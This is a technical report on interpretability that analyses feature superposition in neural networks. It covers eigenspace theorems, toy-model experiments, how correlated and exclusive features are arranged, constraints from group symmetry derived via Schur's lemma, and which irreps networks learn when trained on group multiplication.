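Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, approach the same shapes from the fractional dimensionalities. They study the matrix

F = Σᵢ WᵢWᵢᵀ

which for unit vectors is the sum of the projection matrices used in the packing bounds. An eigenspace of F is a subspace in which F stretches every vector by the same factor λ. Their theorem says that if the fractional dimensionalities add up to the full width d, then every feature direction lies in a single eigenspace of F.

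The proof starts from the inequality behind Fred Zhang's comment on the 2022 paper. This inequality says that each Dᵢ is at most the feature's leverage score, so if the Dᵢ add up to d, each must equal its leverage score. The inequality is an instance of Cauchy–Schwarz, so equality holds only when FWᵢ = λWᵢ for some number λ.

Features with different values of λ are then perpendicular, because the eigenspaces of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular to each other. Within one eigenspace, the matrices WᵢWᵢᵀ add up to λ times the identity, so the directions cover the eigenspace evenly, and each feature's share of a dimension is Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖²/λ. For unit vectors, λ is 2 for an antipodal pair, 3/2 for a triangle and 5/2 for a pentagon.

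The theorem assumes full capacity, and the support for that assumption comes from observing trained models. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 models with 1,024 independent features, at 32 widths between 16 and 512 and 50 levels of sparsity, with two runs each. In all of them the Dᵢ added up to approximately d. The small shortfalls mattered most at high sparsity, where some features spread over several eigenspaces. The theorem therefore fits worst at high sparsity, which is also where superposition is strongest. Ivanov and colleagues have not tested the assumption outside toy models.

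The theorem also doesn't fully determine shape, despite the claim that it gives "a complete description of the geometries". Two pentagons in perpendicular planes have the same λ, so they belong to one four-dimensional eigenspace. Ten directions spread evenly through those four dimensions would also satisfy the theorem. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that evenness alone identifies only simplices, the shapes with one more corner than dimensions, such as triangles and tetrahedra. Full capacity therefore separates pentagons from triangles, but explaining why pentagons form requires the loss, as in Jermyn's argument.

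The same condition holds for subspaces, but the 3,200 runs do not address whether training would reach full capacity with blocks.

### When features get no direction at all

A network can also leave features out. Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity of one feature in the pentagon. Making it more frequent pushed the other four away from it, and making it rarer drew them closer. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the other four, its vector shrank to zero and those four formed two antipodal pairs.

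Scherlis and colleagues calculate which features get a dimension, a share of one, or nothing in the squaring model. The result depends on the kurtosis κ, the average fourth power of a feature after scaling it to variance 1, which is high for features that are usually zero. If v is the importance above which a feature gets its own dimension, features with importance below 2v/(κ − 1) get nothing, and those in between share dimensions. If a feature is 1 or −1 with equal probability on a fraction p of inputs and zero on the rest, κ is 1/p. Sharing requires κ above 3, which for such features means p below a third. At p = 1%, features can share dimensions even if one is almost 50 times as important as another.

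A trained model can represent some features and not others even when the features are statistically identical. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the ReLU model on 10,000 independent features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow layers, the features split into two groups, one with vectors of substantial length and one with vectors close to zero. As the width grew, more features had substantial vectors, until at a critical width all of them did. At every width, the number of features with substantial vectors exceeded the number of dimensions, so even the narrow layers used superposition.

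The critical width comes from comparing two costs. Leaving out a feature costs the same at any width. Storing it costs interference, which falls in proportion to 1/d and grows with the number s of active features. The costs are comparable when d is of order

s log(N/s)

Guo and colleagues note that this is also the classical width for recovering sparse signals in compressed sensing. If the parallel extends to k-dimensional features, the critical width would be of order sk + s log(N/s), but this is a guess because their features are single directions. With multidimensional features, the network could also keep some of a feature's dimensions and drop the others, a compromise that their model does not have.

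### Features that switch on together, and features that never do

The 2022 experiments on correlated features come closer to the multidimensional case. Elhage and colleagues built correlated sets, in which the features are either all zero or all active, and each active feature takes its own random value between 0 and 1. They also built anticorrelated sets, in which at most one feature is active at a time.

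With two correlated pairs of features in two dimensions, the trained model placed the features in each pair at right angles. When the pairs were anticorrelated, it placed the features in each pair in opposite directions. These arrangements fit the argument about simultaneous interference, since making features perpendicular helps most when they are active together. With two correlated sets of ten features in ten dimensions, each set formed a nearly perpendicular basis.

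Ten perpendicular directions span all ten dimensions, so the two sets occupy the same subspace, with δ = 1 and an average overlap of 1. This is the worst possible arrangement by the packing bounds, but it works because the values are never negative. In the simplest case, one pair points along the positive horizontal and vertical axes and the other along the negative ones. When only the first pair is active, its values are read correctly, and the second pair's readings are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero. If the values could have either sign, no readout could identify which pair was active.

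Three correlated pairs do not have enough room for this in two dimensions. When each pair was active on less than about 5% of inputs, the six directions formed a hexagon with partners side by side. Elhage and colleagues do not get this arrangement with six independent features. Partners 60° apart add to each other's readings, but only on inputs where both are active, so neither produces a false reading for an inactive partner. When the pairs were active more often, partners merged into one direction that stored only their sum. One pair merged when each pair was active on roughly 5 to 15% of inputs, two at 15 to 20%, and all three at 25 to 50%.

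This is an example of dropping part of a multidimensional feature, and for these pairs it loses little. For two independent values between 0 and 1, the sum accounts for seven eighths of the total mean square and the difference for one eighth. A circle centred on zero has no dominant direction, and projecting it onto any line loses half its variance, so a network has less reason to drop one of its dimensions.

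*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* applies exclusive groups to a larger model. The model has 12 dimensions and 40 features, split into two groups of 20. On each input, each group independently has one active feature with probability 75% and none otherwise. After training, features from different groups were always perpendicular, while features in the same group overlapped. Each group used five dimensions, so two of the twelve apparently went unused. The reconstruction missed 5.9% of the variance.

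The paper argues that mutual exclusion matters more for superposition than sparsity does. Comparing the exclusive groups with 40 independent features of the same frequency supports this. In both cases, each feature is active on 3.75% of inputs, and an average input contains 0.56 pairs of active features from different groups. Independent features would add 0.53 pairs from the same group, whereas exclusive groups add none. In the trained network, the only features that overlap are ones that are never active together.

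Even so, features within a group interfere with one another. Each group has twenty features in five dimensions, where at most ten directions can avoid positive inner products with one another. Some active features must therefore produce positive false readings, which the bias can only partly remove.

Neither type of group is irreducible under the strict definition of Engels and colleagues, which rules out features that are separable or mixtures. A correlated set is separable because its values are independent once the set is active. An exclusive group, such as dog breeds, is a mixture. A circle's coordinates are active together, as in a correlated set, but they constrain each other, as in an exclusive group.

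### A circle made of twelve features

An experiment in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* comes closer to a circle. Its inputs are twelve binary features that stand for the months. For each input, the experimenters draw a hidden angle θ, which is one of the twelve month angles plus a little noise. Month k, at angle θₖ, is then active with a probability whose log-odds are

β cos(θ − θₖ) + b

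so neighbouring months tend to be active together and opposite ones seldom are. With the default values that the appendix lists, β = 5 and b = −2, about four of the twelve are active at once. These inputs are much denser than those behind the pentagon.

Without a ReLU, the network stores the top principal components at every width, as theory predicts, and arranges the months in a circle. With a ReLU, it does the same at widths below six, but from six to ten it places the months in antipodal pairs. Twelve features need at least six dimensions to form antipodal pairs along perpendicular lines. Opposite months are suitable pairs because they are active together on only about 0.5% of inputs. At width twelve, each month has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and the months no longer form a circle.

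In the circular arrangement, interference improves the reconstruction. If the inputs were exactly cos(θ − θₖ) instead of noisy zeros and ones, all twelve would depend on a point in a plane, and a linear network of width two could reconstruct them perfectly. Its twelve direction vectors would each have a squared length of 1/6, so a month's own input would supply only a sixth of its reconstructed value, and the other months would supply the rest. Without this interference, the correct value would shrink to a sixth of its size.

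The paper also trains the model on text, where the correlations occur naturally and the features are still known. Each input records which of the 10,000 most frequent words appear in a Wikipedia passage. At width 1,000, the directions of the month words form a circle, as they do in a principal component analysis of the data. Seasonal words lie near their associated months. When "Christmas" is the only word in the input, its reconstructed value is about 0.2 instead of 1, and words such as "December" raise it. If all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel.

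The ReLU is still necessary. Words connected with the Beatles have a validation R² above 0.5, although the network reconstructs them at close to zero when they appear alone. Most of the evidence for them comes from other words in the passage. When those other words appear without "Beatles", the bias and the ReLU suppress the false reading. In a model of width 800, a linear decoder could recover 522 of the most frequent words at an R² threshold of 0.5, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder.

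Constructive interference also requires smaller weights. If every feature needs a vector of length about 1, the squared weights add up to about N. For a projection onto d principal components, they add up to only d. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, should therefore favour the projection. In the text models, words clustered by meaning at width 200. The clusters weakened at width 800 but reappeared at that width with weight decay.

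However, words can cluster by meaning even when the network stores them inaccurately, as those with an R² below 0.3 did. The network can place a rare word among related words because they share a context, even if it lacks the capacity to represent whether that particular word is present.

### Sharing a plane and filling it

A circle in a trained layer can therefore come from several one-dimensional features that share a plane, as the month words do, or from one two-dimensional feature. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* calls the first case presence-coding, because the network stores whether each of several things is present. It contrasts this with value-coding, in which the network stores a number that a linear map can read off, such as a coordinate or the sine of an angle.

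The two cases differ in which points of the plane are meaningful. If January and July are separate features in opposite directions, an input with both gives the same vector as an input with neither. If a single feature stores the time of year, an input can't have both values at once, but a point halfway between January and February is valid.

Groups of correlated features and single multidimensional features also respond differently to extra width. Separate month features spread apart as the layer gets wider, because the network has to output each one individually. In the text models, the months became nearly perpendicular at a width where the Roman numerals still formed an ordered pattern. A feature that consists of two numbers gains nothing from a third dimension, so it can stay in a plane however wide the layer is.

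By this standard, the features that a layer represents for the twelve synthetic months depend on its width. The experimenters draw each month independently given the hidden angle, so two numbers cannot determine all twelve values. A layer of width two mostly keeps the shared angle, a single two-dimensional feature that no individual input represents, while a layer of width twelve keeps each month's value.

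For value-coding, the paper trains a network to say in which of eight compass directions one American city lies from another. No pair of cities appears more than once, so the data contain no pattern of co-occurrence that could produce a map. A linear probe recovers the coordinates of cities it has not seen, with an average R² of 0.98. Keeping only the coordinate directions lowers the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only those directions lowers it to 22%. The network thus uses a two-dimensional subspace that its task requires. However, the layer has spare capacity and holds only one such subspace, so the experiment does not show many of them in superposition.

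None of these experiments trains a bottleneck on many features that are each k-dimensional. The 2022 model would need changes to do this, because its ReLU output cannot produce the negative coordinates of a circle. Splitting each coordinate into a positive and a negative part would make the inputs suitable for a ReLU, but it would also introduce preferred axes, which a circle does not have. A fairer test would give the network whole blocks of coordinates and an output that depends on the length of each block, as in the block soft-threshold, and have the network learn where to place the subspaces during training.

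## What symmetry does to interference when features are irreps

The packing bounds allow two subspaces to meet at any set of principal angles, and training determines which angles occur. But if a group acts on the inputs and the layer's activations change by a linear map under each group element, then by Schur's lemma the overlap matrix between two irreps can take only a few simple forms. The lemma uses "irreducible" in the algebraic sense, and a feature can be irreducible in either the algebraic or the statistical sense without being irreducible in the other.

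### Two meanings of "irreducible"

Suppose a feature takes three values equally often, and a network places them at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on zero. The triangle's plane is the two-dimensional irrep of S₃, which permutes the corners. Statistically, however, the feature is a mixture, because two of the corners lie on a line that excludes the third, and this one-dimensional part accounts for two thirds of the inputs. Subtracting the mean from the dog-breed example of Engels and colleagues, with three equally common breeds, gives this triangle.

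Under the literal definition, the weekdays are also a mixture, but the triangle does badly on the graded measure as well. A thin band around a line can hold 67% of the triangle's values, compared with 29% of the weekdays'.

The opposite disagreement occurs for the curve

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t)

with t spread evenly around the circle. Shifting t by an angle s turns the first two coordinates by s and the last two by 2s. The four-dimensional space therefore splits into two planes, each an irrep of the circle group, which consists of all shifts of t.

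The curve is nevertheless statistically irreducible. A flat three-dimensional slice of the space meets it in at most four points, so no lower-dimensional part contains a positive share of the inputs. No rotation can split the coordinates into two independent groups either, because plotting a coordinate from one group against a coordinate from the other would then fill a rectangle, and the curve can only trace a path with no area. Both arguments are derived here from the definition of Engels and colleagues, who do not discuss this curve.

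A layer can store one of the two planes and drop the other without breaking the symmetry, even though the statistical test treats all four coordinates as a single feature. From here on, "irrep" has the algebraic meaning.

### What Schur's lemma implies for the overlap matrix

Suppose a network reads emails and stores two features, the weekday the email was written and the weekday of the meeting it proposes. Moving every date forward by a day changes both features. In general, let g be an element of a group that acts on the inputs, and let ρᵢ(g) be the matrix by which g changes the value of feature i.

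The argument rests on two assumptions. The group must act linearly on the layer, so that changing the input by g multiplies the activation vector by a matrix R(g). The way the network writes features must also respect this action:

R(g)Vᵢ = Vᵢρᵢ(g)

In words, changing a value and then writing it gives the same result as writing it and then applying R(g).

It also helps if all these matrices preserve lengths. For a finite group, we can always arrange this by averaging the inner product over the group. The angles below are measured with this invariant inner product, which may differ from the ordinary one in the layer's own coordinates.

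Since R(g) preserves lengths, the overlap matrix M = VᵢᵀVⱼ satisfies

ρᵢ(g)M = VᵢᵀR(g)Vⱼ = Mρⱼ(g)

for every g. This is the condition in Schur's lemma. As Gibson, Tubbenhauer and Williamson (2024), in *Equivariant neural networks and piecewise linear representation theory*, state the lemma, a linear map that respects the action between two real irreps is either invertible or zero. The reason is that the vectors M sends to zero form a subspace that the group maps to itself, and an irrep has only two of those, the zero vector and the whole space. The same goes for the vectors that M can produce.

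If M is invertible, the two irreps are the same up to a choice of axes. Different irreps therefore have M = 0, so their subspaces are perpendicular and the features don't interfere with each other. Their dimensions must add up to at most d, however sparse the features are.

For example, the cyclic group C₁₀₁ has 50 planes with different frequencies. A layer of width 64 can hold at most 32 of them, because planes with different frequencies must be orthogonal. This limits the number of different frequencies, but any number of features can share a frequency. The toy models formed orthogonal groups of features when the loss favoured them, whereas here the symmetry requires them.

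Two copies of the same irrep can overlap, but they must be isoclinic, meaning that all the principal angles between them are equal. We can choose orthonormal bases in which the group acts on both copies by the same matrices ρ(g). Let M be the matrix of inner products between the two bases. Then MᵀM is symmetric and commutes with every ρ(g), so the group maps each of its eigenspaces to itself. An irrep has no invariant subspaces except zero and itself, so MᵀM has only one eigenspace and is a multiple of the identity. The singular values of M, which are the cosines of the principal angles, are therefore all equal.

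*Representation Learning for Equivariant Inference with Guarantees* (2025) proves the corresponding facts for linear maps between function spaces. These maps do not mix different irreps, and each singular value repeats at least as many times as its irrep has dimensions. The application to stored features is this report's own derivation.

Two copies of an irrep therefore cannot form the shared-line pair of planes from the earlier example, with cosines 1 and 0, but they can form the tilted pair, with both cosines equal. The average overlap is now exactly δ², where δ is the worst-case overlap, so each determines the other.

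A similar result holds without any inner product. Suppose a linear readout Uᵢ respects the group action, so that UᵢR(g) = ρᵢ(g)Uᵢ. Then UᵢVⱼ satisfies the condition in Schur's lemma, so UᵢVⱼ = 0 whenever ρᵢ and ρⱼ are inequivalent irreps. This covers layers in which the subspaces are not orthogonal in the ordinary coordinates.

### Three types of irrep

For two copies of the same irrep, the overlap matrix is a scalar times a length-preserving matrix. Which length-preserving matrices can occur depends on the irrep.

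S₃ acts on its plane by 120° turns and flips. A matrix M that commutes with a 120° turn must have the form aI + bJ, where J is a quarter turn. A flip reverses the direction of J, so if M also commutes with flips, then b = 0 and M = aI. A false reading is then a scaled-down copy of the value of the feature that causes it, possibly with its sign reversed.

The weekday plane's symmetry group has no flips, so b can take any value. M is a scaled rotation, and the false reading appears at a fixed angle from the true value. If that angle were 51.4°, an email written on a Monday would always produce a weak false reading of a Tuesday meeting.

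The only remaining case is an irrep of quaternionic type. *A PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound for Equivariant Networks* (2022) classifies real irreps by how they decompose over the complex numbers. An irrep of real type stays irreducible, one of complex type splits into two different irreps, and one of quaternionic type splits into two copies of the same irrep. The matrices that commute with the action form a space of one, two or four dimensions, respectively. In the quaternionic case, these matrices behave like the quaternions, a number system with three imaginary units that each square to −1. They are still scaled rotations, and they act on a space whose dimension is a multiple of four.

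According to *Computing equivariant matrices on homogeneous spaces for Geometric Deep Learning* (2023), every nontrivial irrep of the rotations of a circle is of complex type, while every irrep of the rotations of three-dimensional space is of real type. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports that the type also affects the trained weights of networks that learn group multiplication, where real, complex and quaternionic irreps give matrices of approximate rank one, two and four, respectively.

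### Packing copies of an irrep is packing lines

A layer of dimension d can hold at most d/k copies of a k-dimensional irrep of real type. *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the standard theorem that a space on which a compact group acts by length-preserving matrices splits into perpendicular irreps. If m of these are copies of the k-dimensional irrep, they take up mk dimensions, so mk is at most d.

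A feature of this kind may spread over several of the m copies. The part of Vᵢ that writes into one copy is a k-by-k matrix that commutes with the action, so it is a number times the identity. The feature therefore writes its value z into the first copy with one weight, into the second copy with another, and so on. The m weights form a vector wᵢ of length 1, because the columns of Vᵢ have length 1. The overlap matrix between two features is

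M = (wᵢ · wⱼ) I

Schur's lemma thus makes packing N copies of the irrep with overlap at most δ in width d the same problem as packing N lines in d/k dimensions, if k divides d and the layer contains no other irreps. The copying construction from the packing results was one option among many for arbitrary subspaces, but for irreps of real type it is the only arrangement that respects the symmetry.

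Symmetry reduces capacity. For arbitrary subspaces, the logarithm of the number that fit grows roughly as dδ², with no division by k. Copies of an irrep have the same limits as directions in d/k dimensions, so the logarithm of their number is at most a multiple of (d/k)δ² log(1/δ) in the range where Alon's bound applies. At width 4,096 with k = 8 and δ = 0.3, the guaranteed number falls from 5 × 10³⁸ random subspaces to 5 × 10⁹ copies. The restriction matters more at widths closer to k.

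For irreps of complex type, the weights wᵢ are complex numbers, and for quaternionic type they are quaternions. The extra freedom allows smaller overlaps. In width 2k, two weights describe each feature, and one can represent the features as points on a sphere. The sphere is an ordinary circle for real type, the surface of a ball for complex type, and a four-dimensional sphere for quaternionic type. Two points separated by an angle α, seen from the centre, correspond to subspaces with

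δ² = (1 + cos α)/2

Spreading the points as far apart as possible gives the smallest worst-case overlap:

| Copies in width 2k | Real type | Complex type | Quaternionic type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Two entries in the derived table correspond to arrangements that packing theorists know well. Four complex lines in two dimensions can all meet at the same angle, as can six quaternionic lines. Iverson and O describe how to turn complex lines into real planes, and quaternionic lines into complex planes, without changing the number of subspaces or the ratio of width to dimension. Four weekday-like planes of the same frequency can therefore share four dimensions with δ = 0.58, whereas for four copies of the S₃ plane δ is at least 0.71.

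### Six copies of an icosahedral irrep

A regular icosahedron has 20 triangular faces and 12 corners. Sixty rotations bring it back onto itself, and they form the group A₅. This group preserves no line or plane in three-dimensional space, so the space is an irrep with k = 3.

The representation of the icosahedron's rotation group on three-dimensional space is of real type, meaning that only multiples of the identity commute with every rotation in the group. A matrix that commutes with the 72° turn about a corner must map that corner's axis to itself, since the axis is the only line the turn leaves fixed. It must therefore preserve all six axes that join opposite corners. Since no three of these axes lie in a plane, only a multiple of the identity can preserve them all.

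Suppose a layer of width 9 consists of three copies of this irrep. Such a layer arises naturally inside the regular representation, which *Algebraic Priors for Approximately Equivariant Networks* (2025) defines as the action of a group on itself. A network has this representation if it gives each of the 60 group elements its own axis, and exactly nine of the 60 dimensions belong to copies of this irrep.

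The reduction turns six features in this layer into six lines in three dimensions, and the six axes of an icosahedron are again a good choice. With φ = 1.618, their directions are (0, ±1, φ), (±1, φ, 0) and (φ, 0, ±1), each divided by its length of 1.902. The feature with direction (0, 1, φ) writes nothing into the first copy, 0.53z into the second and 0.85z into the third.

Any two of the six directions have an inner product of φ/3.618 in absolute value, which is 0.447, or 1/√5. Every overlap matrix is therefore 0.447 times the identity, up to sign, and all the cosines equal 1/√5. The Welch-type bound gives the same number:

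√((6·3 − 9)/(9·5)) = 1/√5

Features whose dimensions total 18 share a nine-dimensional space with the least overlap possible for any arrangement, symmetric or not. When one feature is active, each of the others gives a false reading of 0.447 times the true value. A threshold on length removes these false readings.

This example uses the icosahedron in two unrelated ways. Its rotations act on the value of each feature, and its axes separate the features from one another. The same six directions would work for any three-dimensional irrep of real type, such as the one given by the rotations of a cube.

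Narrowing the layer by one dimension, to eight, shows how much the symmetry can increase interference. Without the symmetry constraint, six three-dimensional subspaces fit into eight dimensions with δ = 0.5. With A₅ symmetry, eight dimensions hold only two whole copies of the irrep, and the features cannot use the remaining two dimensions. The six features then correspond to six lines in a plane, which have a worst-case overlap of at least 0.87.

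In matrix form, this arrangement is a Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of one matrix with that entry times a second matrix. Here the first matrix holds the six directions and the second is the 3-by-3 identity. Calderbank and colleagues prove that if the directions meet the bound, so does their Kronecker product with any orthogonal matrix. Like the separate rotations that King allows, replacing the identity with such a matrix changes the axes inside each subspace but not the subspace itself.

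A researcher who measures M in a trained network does not know the right axes for each feature, so M may look like a scaled rotation even for real type. Multiplying the overlap matrices around a loop of three features, M₁₂M₂₃M₃₁, cancels the effect of the unknown axes. The product must be a multiple of the identity for real type, but for complex type it may include a rotation, such as the quarter turn for the four equally spaced complex lines.

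### Groups that permute the features

So far, the group has changed each feature's value but left its subspace in place. A group can also map one feature's subspace onto another's, as when rotating an image turns a horizontal edge into a vertical one. *Totally Symmetric Grassmannian Codes* (Fickus, Iverson and colleagues, 2024) uses groups this way to construct packings of subspaces.

The construction starts with a group that acts on the whole layer as a single irrep, and a subspace that some smaller group inside it preserves. The packing consists of the images of this subspace under the larger group. The sum of their projection matrices commutes with the group, so by the same eigenspace argument as before it is a multiple of the identity. If the group can also map any pair of subspaces in the packing to any other pair, then all pairs have the same average overlap, and if one pair is isoclinic,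 all of them are.

With S₃ acting on the plane, this gives three lines 60° apart. A larger example is the five-dimensional irrep of S₅, the group of permutations of five objects. The permutations that fix one object preserve a plane in this irrep. The five images of that plane have δ = ½, and the overlap matrix of one pair is half the identity. Since k = 2 does not divide d = 5, the packing could not have come from a Kronecker product with a set of lines.

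The packings in Fickus and colleagues' main theorem are totally symmetric, which means that every permutation of the subspaces comes from a length-preserving map. This could make decoding easier to analyse. The restricted isometry property is normally impractical to verify, but in these packings a length-preserving map takes any set of subspaces to any other set of the same size, so checking one set is enough. They leave the resulting guarantees for later work. They also note that lines which meet the Welch bound cannot have this much symmetry except in trivial cases, whereas subspaces of higher dimension can.

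### Independent symmetries leave no room for superposition

In the email example, the two weekdays can also change separately, since a sender can move the meeting without changing the day of writing. If each of these changes acts linearly on the whole layer, the two planes must be perpendicular because they are different irreps of the combined group. That group contains separate shifts for each day, and each day's shifts leave the other day's plane fixed.

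A direct derivation works for any number of features and needs no inner product. Suppose each feature i has its own finite group, which acts on that feature's value as a nontrivial irrep and leaves all other features unchanged. Let Aᵢ be the average of the layer's matrices Rᵢ(g) over this group. Averaging a value of feature i over the group gives a vector that the group leaves fixed, and the only such vector in a nontrivial irrep is zero. Aᵢ therefore sends feature i's subspace to zero and leaves every other feature's contribution unchanged.

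Now suppose the contributions of some features cancel:

V₁z₁ + V₂z₂ + … + V_N z_N = 0

Applying Aᵢ removes only the i-th term, and the remaining terms must still sum to zero, so Vᵢzᵢ must be zero. This holds for every i, so no set of nonzero contributions can cancel, and the feature dimensions sum to at most d. Exact linear symmetry for each feature separately is therefore incompatible with superposition.

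For example, the three planes in four dimensions with δ = ½ have weight vectors that lie 120° apart and add up to zero, so writing the same value z into all three features gives the zero vector. If feature 1 alone then rotates, the activation vector should become V₁(ρ(g)z − z), which is not zero. No linear map can make this change, because every linear map sends zero to zero. The problem disappears when one group rotates all three features together, because their contributions still cancel.

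Most architectures do not build in symmetries beyond translation (*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, 2024), so whether real networks satisfy the assumption is an empirical question. Erdogan and Lucic (2025) test a version of the assumption in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*. They extend the usual hypothesis that features are directions by assuming that a group acts linearly on the entire layer and moves the features without changing how strongly each one is active.

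Their test images contain four of eight possible shapes in four positions. The group consists of 90° rotations and, in some runs, flips. The three networks are two autoencoders they trained on these images and a vision transformer that others had trained on photographs. For each network, they fitted matrices that predict the activations for a transformed image from those for the original. These matrices explained more than 97% of the variance in every case.

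This is good evidence for linearity under a small group that moves the whole image at once. It does not bear on the conflict above, because no transformation in the experiment turns one shape and leaves the others alone. The paper's toy model, which embeds up to 32 features in 16 dimensions, does not bear on it either. A single matrix transforms all the features together, so the symmetry is exact despite the superposition.

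### How a symmetry can hold on sparse inputs

The proof of the conflict relies on inputs whose contributions cancel, which requires several active features. Iverson and O prove that any ⌈1/δ⌉ (1/δ rounded up) of the subspaces are linearly independent, so inputs with at most half that many active features all have different activation vectors. At δ = 0.1, this covers five active features, as the earlier recovery guarantee did.

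On such inputs, one can define the symmetry exactly. A decoder finds the active features and their values, changes one value, and recomputes the sum. For any fixed set of active features, this is a linear map on the subspaces involved. No single linear map on the layer agrees with the maps for every set, so the symmetry is exact but only piecewise linear.

A single linear map can still come close. The matrix

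R₁(g) = I + V₁(ρ₁(g) − I)V₁ᵀ

rotates feature 1's plane and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone. It is exact for feature 1, and its only errors come from the other active features, which overlap slightly with that plane. Take randomly oriented planes at width 1,000, six active features of length 1, and a rotation by one weekday. The true change has length 0.87, while the error from the five other features has a typical length of 0.09. In squared length, the error is 1% of the change.

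A linear fit can therefore explain about 99% of what happens when one feature changes, even in a layer with heavy superposition, so we cannot tell from a score such as 97% alone whether a linear symmetry is exact or approximate. A sharper test is to apply two symmetries in both orders and compare the results, because exact symmetries of separate features commute, while rotations in two overlapping planes do not. In this example, swapping the order of two weekday steps moves the result by about 0.03 for an input with one of the two features active.

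The decoder's nonlinear step also has to respect the symmetry. Thresholding a block's length works for any group that preserves lengths, but applying a ReLU to each coordinate generally does not. Gibson and colleagues argue that networks with coordinatewise activations can be exactly symmetric only if the group permutes the coordinates. The two-dimensional irrep of S₃ fails this condition when it is represented with two coordinates. Using three neurons that the group permutes satisfies it, but requires an extra dimension for the trivial irrep.

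Even when the group permutes the neurons, a ReLU lets different irreps affect one another, which Schur's lemma rules out for linear maps. Gibson and colleagues compare the effect to the overtones of a plucked string. Applying a ReLU to sin x halves the amplitude of the original wave and adds a constant, a wave of frequency 2 with amplitude 0.21, and waves of frequency 4, 6 and so on. So two planes with frequencies 1 and 2 can interfere after the next layer's ReLU even if they are perpendicular in the layer that stores them.

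## Which irreps networks store when trained on group multiplication

Schur's lemma limits how irreps can share a layer, but it does not determine whether a trained network stores any irreps, or which ones. The best evidence comes from small networks trained to multiply group elements. The irreps are not built into these networks, and all the irreps of the groups involved are known, so researchers can compare what a network learned with everything it could have learned.

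### Multiplying matrices and taking a trace

Chughtai and colleagues train networks to take two group elements, x and y, and identify their product xy. Each element is given as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the coordinate for that element and 0 in the coordinates for all the others, so the input contains no information about the group's structure. The networks train on 40% of the multiplication table and are tested on the rest. The main architecture maps x and y separately to 256 numbers each, combines them in a hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, and gives every group element z a score, with the highest-scoring element taken as the answer.

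The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues propose uses an irrep ρ of dimension k:

1. The embeddings turn x and y into the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy).
3. The output layer scores each candidate z by the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), which equals the trace of ρ(xyz⁻¹).

The trace of ρ(g) is at most k, and it equals k only when ρ(g) is the identity matrix. The correct z makes xyz⁻¹ the identity, so it gets the highest possible score. No other candidate ties with it if the irrep is faithful, meaning that different elements have different matrices.

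For example, in the standard irrep of S₅, the 120 permutations of five objects act on lists of five numbers that add up to zero, so k = 4. The trace is the number of objects that stay in place, minus one, so the correct answer scores 4 and an answer that is wrong by one swap scores 2. The sign irrep assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. It cannot solve the task alone because 60 candidates tie for the highest score, but adding half its trace to that of the standard irrep raises the gap between the correct answer and the best wrong one from 2 to 3.

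The multiplication is the hard part, because a ReLU layer adds its inputs. For the sign irrep, four neurons are enough. If s and t are each 1 or −1, then

ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) = 2st

Larger matrices take more neurons, and the network multiplies them only approximately.

Chughtai and colleagues looked most closely at one S₅ network, which learned the sign and standard irreps. Its embedding matrices had rank 17 out of a possible 120, with 16 from the standard irrep and 1 from the sign. Removing the ρ(xy) part of the standard irrep from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, compared with 4.79 for guessing uniformly among the 120 elements.

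### The cost of an irrep

Storing a k-dimensional irrep can take k or k² dimensions, depending on how the next layer uses it. If the layer only has to record where each group element x sends one fixed vector v, it stores ρ(x)v, which takes k dimensions. The set of all these vectors is the orbit of v. In the standard irrep of S₅, four dimensions can distinguish all 120 permutations if the five coordinates of v are all different.

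Computing the trace requires every entry of the matrix, which takes k² dimensions, or 16 for the standard irrep. The k columns of ρ(x) are separate orbits, so the full matrix amounts to k copies of the irrep.

The irreps of S₅ have dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, and all of them can be written with real matrices. As for S₃, the squares add up to the order of the group, which is its number of elements:

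1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120

Storing all the irreps in full therefore takes as many dimensions as the one-hot input. A network that needs the full matrices can use fewer dimensions only by leaving out some irreps or letting them overlap.

Each plane of a cyclic group takes up two dimensions rather than k² = 4, because its rotation matrices have four entries but only two different numbers up to sign, cos θ and sin θ. C₁₁₃ has 56 planes and the trivial irrep, which together again take up 113 dimensions.

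### The irreps that the networks learned

Chughtai and colleagues trained fully connected networks and one-layer transformers (width 128, with 512 hidden neurons) on seven groups, using four random seeds for each group and architecture. They count an irrep as learned if its traces have a correlation above 0.005 with the network's scores. The dihedral groups D₅₉ and D₆₁ consist of the rotations and reflections of regular polygons, and A₅ contains the even permutations in S₅.

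| Group | Order | Irreps, without the trivial one | Learned by fully connected networks | Learned by transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁₁₃ | 113 | 56 | 10 to 15 | 3 to 4 |
| C₁₁₈ | 118 | 59 | 11 to 12 | 3 to 5 |
| D₅₉ | 118 | 30 | 9 to 12 | 3 to 5 |
| D₆₁ | 122 | 31 | 11 to 15 | 3 to 9 |
| S₅ | 120 | 6 | 2 to 4 | 2 |
| S₆ | 720 | 10 | 3 to 5 | 1 to 2 |
| A₅ | 60 | 4 | 3 to 4 | 1 to 3 |

The learned irreps explain more than 98% of the variance of the embeddings in every fully connected network. Most networks learned fewer than half of the irreps, although one A₅ network learned all four. The transformers learned fewer irreps than the fully connected networks, even though they have more parameters.

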